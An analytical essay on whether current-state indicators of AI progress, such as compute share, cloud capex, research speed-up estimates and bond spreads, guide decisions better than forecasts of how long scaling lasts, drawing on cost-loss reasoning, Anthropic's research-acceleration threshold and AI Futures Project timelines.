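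A frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. That share has probably risen to between 4% and 5%, because training runs have grown faster than the total. If construction stopped now and runs kept growing 4.5-fold a year, a single run would use 26% of the total in a little over a year. That is the earlier estimate of the most one run could use, so nearly all further progress would then have to come from better methods.

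### How a crash could slow AI

Froth indicators can be a warning that funding might stop, but they can't show whether more computing power still improves models, because share prices reflect who is likely to profit as well as how well the technology works. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost 17% of its value, nearly $600 billion, largely because the Chinese company DeepSeek had produced a strong model at an apparently low cost, which made AI seem more efficient. In November 2026, the month of Nvidia's steepest losses, a model set a new record on Epoch AI's capability index.

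A crash could still slow AI by reducing its funding. Developers that depend on new investment would find it harder to raise money and would buy less computing power. Lenders would demand higher interest from companies such as CoreWeave, which would then cancel projects. Cloud companies would expect less revenue and cut their own spending. Chip orders would fall within months, but data centres already under construction would keep opening, so much of the effect on training would come a year or two later. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that capability grows in proportion to compute, progress would slow too.

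The main reply is that the richest companies don't need outside money. In early 2026, an analyst at the investment firm Capital Group argued that the cloud companies could probably fund their AI projects from their own cash and cash flow. Intel kept investing early in the dot-com crash. Its revenue fell by about a fifth in 2001, but it raised capital spending from $6.7 billion to $7.3 billion so that it would have better factories when demand recovered. In 2002 it cut that spending to $4.7 billion.

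The reply is strong for the present level of spending but weaker for its growth. If the five largest cloud companies' operating cash flow keeps growing about 23% a year, it will approach $1 trillion in 2027, when analysts expect their capital spending to be $1.1 trillion. The companies could pay for most of that without borrowing if they stopped buying back shares and ran down their cash, but they couldn't keep increasing spending by 70% a year.

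Some of that cash flow also depends on the investors who would be withdrawing. OpenAI and Anthropic together spend about $90 billion a year on computing, much of it with these cloud companies, and OpenAI's computing bill alone exceeds its revenue. If investors stopped covering the difference, the cloud companies would lose income when they most needed it.

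## Would state indicators lead to better decisions?

Premise 3 of the case for state indicators is that knowing the present state of AI improves decisions more than forecasting how long scaling will last. Even an accurate indicator improves decisions only if some reading would lead its user to act differently.

### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists use a simple rule to decide when a forecast justifies a precaution. Suppose that a precaution costs *C* and avoids a loss of *L* if the event happens. Anyone who takes it pays *C* for certain, while anyone who doesn't take it expects to lose *pL*, where *p* is the chance of the event. It is therefore worth acting when

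$$p>\frac{C}{L}$$

If a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss (*L*) of 5, it is worth taking when the chance of the event is above 20%. *L* includes only the loss that the precaution would prevent, which many forecasts leave unclear. Sarma and colleagues give this as one reason officials underuse forecasts, because knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't help them much in judging whether a given action would change the outcome.

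The earlier recession indicator shows what the rule implies. The chance of a recession was 15% in any given year, 48% after a signal and 4% after no signal. The table gives the average yearly cost for three users who would each lose 5 in a recession.

| Cost of the precaution | Threshold | Average cost without the indicator | Average cost with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.10 (always act) | 0.10 (always act) |
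| 1 | 20% | 0.75 (never act) | 0.40 (act on a signal) |
| 3 | 60% | 0.75 (never act) | 0.75 (never act) |

The indicator is equally accurate in every row, but only the middle user gains from it. It gives her more than half the saving that perfect foresight would. The other two would act the same way whatever it showed, because their thresholds are outside the 4% to 48% range. Whether premise 3 is true therefore depends on who is deciding, and also on how long the action takes.

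### A regulator and a grid planner

Whether scaling lasts until 2028 or 2035 makes almost no difference to a regulator who can impose extra testing on AI systems within six weeks. In those six weeks, the time horizon in METR's data would grow by about 30% at its recent pace of doubling every 3.6 months.

The delay in measurement matters much more. If the indicator takes six months to show a change, the horizon will have grown about fourfold by the time the testing rule takes effect. To have the rule in force before AI systems can complete 160-hour tasks, she would need to set the trigger at about 39 hours, or at 77 hours if the horizon doubles only every seven months. This requires a short-term forecast of growth, but no estimate of when growth will end. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so either trigger would be difficult to use in practice.

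Now consider a grid planner deciding whether to build a power line for new data centres. The line takes six years to build and will be useful only if demand keeps growing until it opens. Building costs 1, and a shortage of power would cost 5, so she should build if there is more than a 20% chance that the growth will last. If the chance of its ending is *h* each year, the condition is

$$(1-h)^6>0.2$$

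which holds when *h* is below about 24%. However accurately she measures today's demand, she still needs a view about *h*. If she builds, she is acting as if the hazard is below 24%, and if she waits, as if it is above. She can't avoid a duration forecast, though a rough one may be enough. Two advisers who put the hazard at 10% and 20% disagree a good deal about how long the boom will last, but both should tell her to build.

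She can also reduce her dependence on the forecast by splitting the project. Suppose buying land and getting permits takes three years, and construction takes another three. She could pay for the first stage now and decide about construction later, when she will know whether demand has kept growing. At that point she needs a forecast for only three years, and construction is worthwhile at any hazard below about 42%. If the boom ends early, she loses the money she spent on land and permits.

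Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend basing safety measures on what AI systems can do, and changes in workforce policy on observed effects such as lost jobs. Premise 3 is plausible for decisions like these, which officials can adjust quickly, but it fails for the power line.

### Thresholds that trigger action

A trigger commits someone to act when a measure passes a threshold. Sahm's proposal was a complete example because it specified both how much unemployment had to rise and the payment that would follow.

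Anthropic's safety policy includes a trigger for AI-accelerated research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would make in two at the baseline pace. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. The baseline is demanding because it is the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much to research, as Cotra (2026) describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

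On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed from its current models. Four days earlier, Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, had concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed it by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, so crossing the threshold was only an early warning.

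A rule based only on observed progress would have needed a standard of proof. METR's main estimate of the speed-up was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A rule that required a central estimate of at least 2 would not have triggered, nor would one that required near certainty that the speed-up was at least 2. But if the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, there was about a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2, so a developer with a 20% threshold under the cost-loss rule should already have acted.

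Benchmarks also lag behind research progress because they measure finished models, which are based on earlier research. In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had happened before. A company that waits for benchmark results to confirm faster progress may take precautions only after the research they were meant to govern.

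Acting on expectations avoids some of that delay, but outsiders can't easily check whether the expectations are sound. Zinner points out that the filing names no future models and gives no size or date for the expected acceleration. Without a size and date, nobody will be able to score the forecast later. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from publishing the company's forecasts of metrics for future models.

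The consequences of crossing the threshold are also less definite than a payment under Sahm's rule. Anthropic's policy calls for recording critical development work and using AI to watch for threats from insiders, including AI systems. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it was still evaluating the implications.

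### Do state readings improve forecasts?

Even a planner who needs a forecast might benefit from a better starting point. Economists have studied this through nowcasting, or estimating the present quarter from incomplete data. The first official estimate of American GDP comes out about a month after the quarter ends, but monthly figures on trade, retail sales and construction arrive earlier. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's GDPNow model uses such figures to estimate the components of GDP, then adds them up. Since 2011, its final estimates have missed the first official growth rate by about 0.8 percentage points on average.

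Nowcasts can still fail badly when something unusual happens. In early 2025 a surge in imports of gold, which GDP largely leaves out, pulled the model's estimate of GDP growth down to about −2.7%, while the first official figure was −0.3%. A person who knew about the gold could correct the estimate, just as some economists corrected their reading of the Sahm rule.

Studies usually find that nowcasting is much more accurate than a simple average for the present quarter, but only slightly more accurate beyond the next quarter. The professional forecasters in An and colleagues' study also did worse further ahead. They predicted most recessions late in the year they occurred, but hardly any a year and a half earlier. Epoch AI's accurate projection of cloud companies' capital spending in early 2026 was in effect a nowcast.

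A striking recent use of a state reading in AI forecasting came from the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario. The group forecasts when AI researchers will become superhuman, meaning that a company would rather use them alone than the best human researchers without AI. In August 2026, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster in the group who expected this soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless developers chose to slow down substantially.

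Their biggest reason was METR's estimate of the current pace at Anthropic. METR had guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of a twofold acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

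| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in AI's research speed-up per point on Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
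| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The methods rely on some of the same evidence, so their rough agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Lifland and colleagues also moved the first date later when they added a second reading, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. It implied slower growth than they had assumed in the model from November's figure alone.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on that second reading. If the part of the speed-up above 1 grows exponentially, a rise from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November leads to 9.6 by the following November. If the May figure was really 1.3, the result is 4.8. METR said that an overall pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate would not surprise it, so errors larger than 0.1 are easily possible. A state reading that shows a forecast was on the wrong track can therefore still be a poor basis for a new date.

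It is also unclear how far one surprising estimate should change a forecast. Suppose METR's report was six times as likely if the speed-up was really that large as it was if the speed-up was smaller. Someone who had given such a large speed-up a 4% chance should then raise that to 20%. To reach 50%, she would need the report to be 24 times as likely. Lifland and colleagues could reply that they had never fully trusted the model behind the 4%, and they do discuss several ways in which it may have been wrong. They also had other evidence. But a very surprising estimate is also more likely to be wrong itself.

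The group's earlier readings were mixed. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures of progress were moving at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The dates hardly moved in August. In November the group judged that acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Progress on the scenario's broad set of measures could be behind schedule while AI's effect on research is ahead, so a forecaster who watched only one of these would have revised her dates in the wrong direction if the other mattered more.

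None of this can be scored until at least the end of 2027. But it shows that a forecast can depend heavily on a measurement of the present, so measurement and forecasting compete less than premise 3 suggests.

### Objections to relying on indicators

Choosing an indicator requires some theory about what matters, as Koopmans argued about business cycles. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, for example, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed how their model estimates when AI could replace human programmers. It had used METR's time horizon, but they had come to think this method had serious weaknesses. Nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. They added one method based on revenue and another based on how much AI speeds up programming, and preferred the one based on speedup.

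Choosing what to measure is a real problem for state indicators, but duration forecasters face it too, and they must then make further assumptions about how the measure will change. Some users can largely avoid the problem by measuring what affects them directly. For example, a grid planner can track megawatts without a theory of machine intelligence.

Companies may also try to influence a measure once something depends on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when authorities use them for control. Anthropic's August statement that AI had not yet doubled its pace of research shows how much discretion a company can have. According to Brinsa, the company privately thought that its central estimate of the speedup, just below two, was more likely too high than too low. That made the public statement defensible, but METR suggested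 that "roughly two" would have been more informative. If crossing a threshold has unwelcome consequences, a company has a reason to prefer methods that produce an estimate of 1.9.

Independent measurement and a graduated response both help limit manipulation. If precautions increase in steps from 1.5 to 2.5, a company gains much less by reporting 1.9 instead of 2. Spending is harder to manipulate than research speed because auditors check the accounts, although a company can still keep some obligations off its balance sheet, as Meta did with its data centre in Louisiana. Sarma and colleagues point out that no developer wants to be the first to share data on how far it has automated its research. They suggest an industry agreement or a government arrangement to establish common measures.

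Indicators may also arrive too late. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI comes in the late 2020s. In the title of their November update, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure", so the delays could grow just as the readings become more important. However, forecasts based on indicators have the same delay. For example, the AI Futures Project changed its dates five days after METR published its estimate.

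The lack of past cycles is the hardest objection to answer. Nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate for AI slowdowns from one or two examples. Some thresholds can be based on their consequences instead of on history, such as the point at which cloud companies' capex exceeds their operating cash flow and they need outside funding. But it would still be unclear how often crossing such a threshold leads to a slowdown. Until there is a longer record, AI indicators are best suited to guiding cheap precautions, which are worth taking even if many signals prove false.

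### A small set of indicators

A useful set of indicators should cover capability, research, spending, data and financing without becoming so large that some indicator is always giving a signal. Someone also has to set the thresholds before seeing the readings. Companies and statisticians often change their thresholds. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the company's policy changes since the previous report. Such changes can be justified, but they should apply only to later readings.

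| Measure | Source and frequency | Threshold | Revision policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI, quarterly | Slowdown: a gain of less than 10 points in four quarters | Keep the first published scores; run old and new methods together for a year |
| Pace of research at leading developers | An outside evaluator such as METR, twice a year | Acceleration: at least a 20% chance that the pace is twice the baseline | Fix the baseline period; list what developers redact |
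| Combined capex of the five largest cloud companies | Company accounts, quarterly | Slowdown: growth below 35% over a year, for two successive quarters, with growth down at three or more companies | Judge by the accounts as first filed; record restatements separately |
| Average passes over training text | Developers' technical reports, at each major release | Shortage: more than four passes in at least three frontier models | Leave undisclosed figures blank; date any correction |
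| Extra interest on AI data centre bonds, compared with other bonds of the same credit rating | Bond prices, monthly | Financing strain: three percentage points or more for three months | Fix the list of bonds each January |

These thresholds are judgements, and other people could reasonably choose different ones. The capability threshold is about half the recent gain of 19 points a year. A stop in progress would trigger it after two quarters, but a halving of the pace would take nearly a year. A higher threshold would be triggered sooner but produce more false alarms. The bond measure compares borrowers with the same rating because the gap between CoreWeave's old and new debt partly reflected differences in security.

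On the latest figures, research pace is past its threshold, since METR's main analysis gives about a 40% chance that it has doubled. Capability and capex are far from their thresholds. Too few developers disclose how often they repeat training text to know whether there is a shortage of it. These indicators can therefore show faster progress as well as a slowdown, which matters to a regulator who might otherwise watch only for a slowdown.

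The same scoring rule can serve all five measures. Each quarter, forecasters would publish the probability that each threshold will be met within the next year. The Brier score for a forecast is

$$(p-o)^2$$

where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the threshold is met and 0.09 if it isn't, and lower is better. The comparison should be with someone who gives the same probability every quarter, because a forecaster who can't beat that has added nothing.

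Premise 3 is about decisions, and Brier scores only measure how accurate forecasts are. To test the premise, a regulator or planner could publish in advance what a precaution would cost her and what she would lose in a slowdown she hadn't prepared for. She could later compare her total costs from following the indicators with those from following a duration forecast. Suppose that a precaution costs 1, a missed slowdown costs 5, and one slowdown occurs in ten years. If the indicators catch it but also give three false alarms, she takes four precautions, at a total cost of 4. A forecast that gives no false alarms but misses the slowdown costs her 5. If each precaution costs 2 instead, the totals are 8 for the indicators and 5 for the forecast, so she would do better to follow the forecast.

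Hamilton distinguishes two ways to run such a test. Researchers can reconstruct what a method would have concluded from the data available at past dates, or they can publish its conclusions in real time and stake their reputations on them. AI has too little history for much reconstruction. Real-time publication could begin next quarter, but a year of forecasts on five related measures would contain far fewer than twenty independent results. It would therefore take several years to show which kind of guidance helped each user more.
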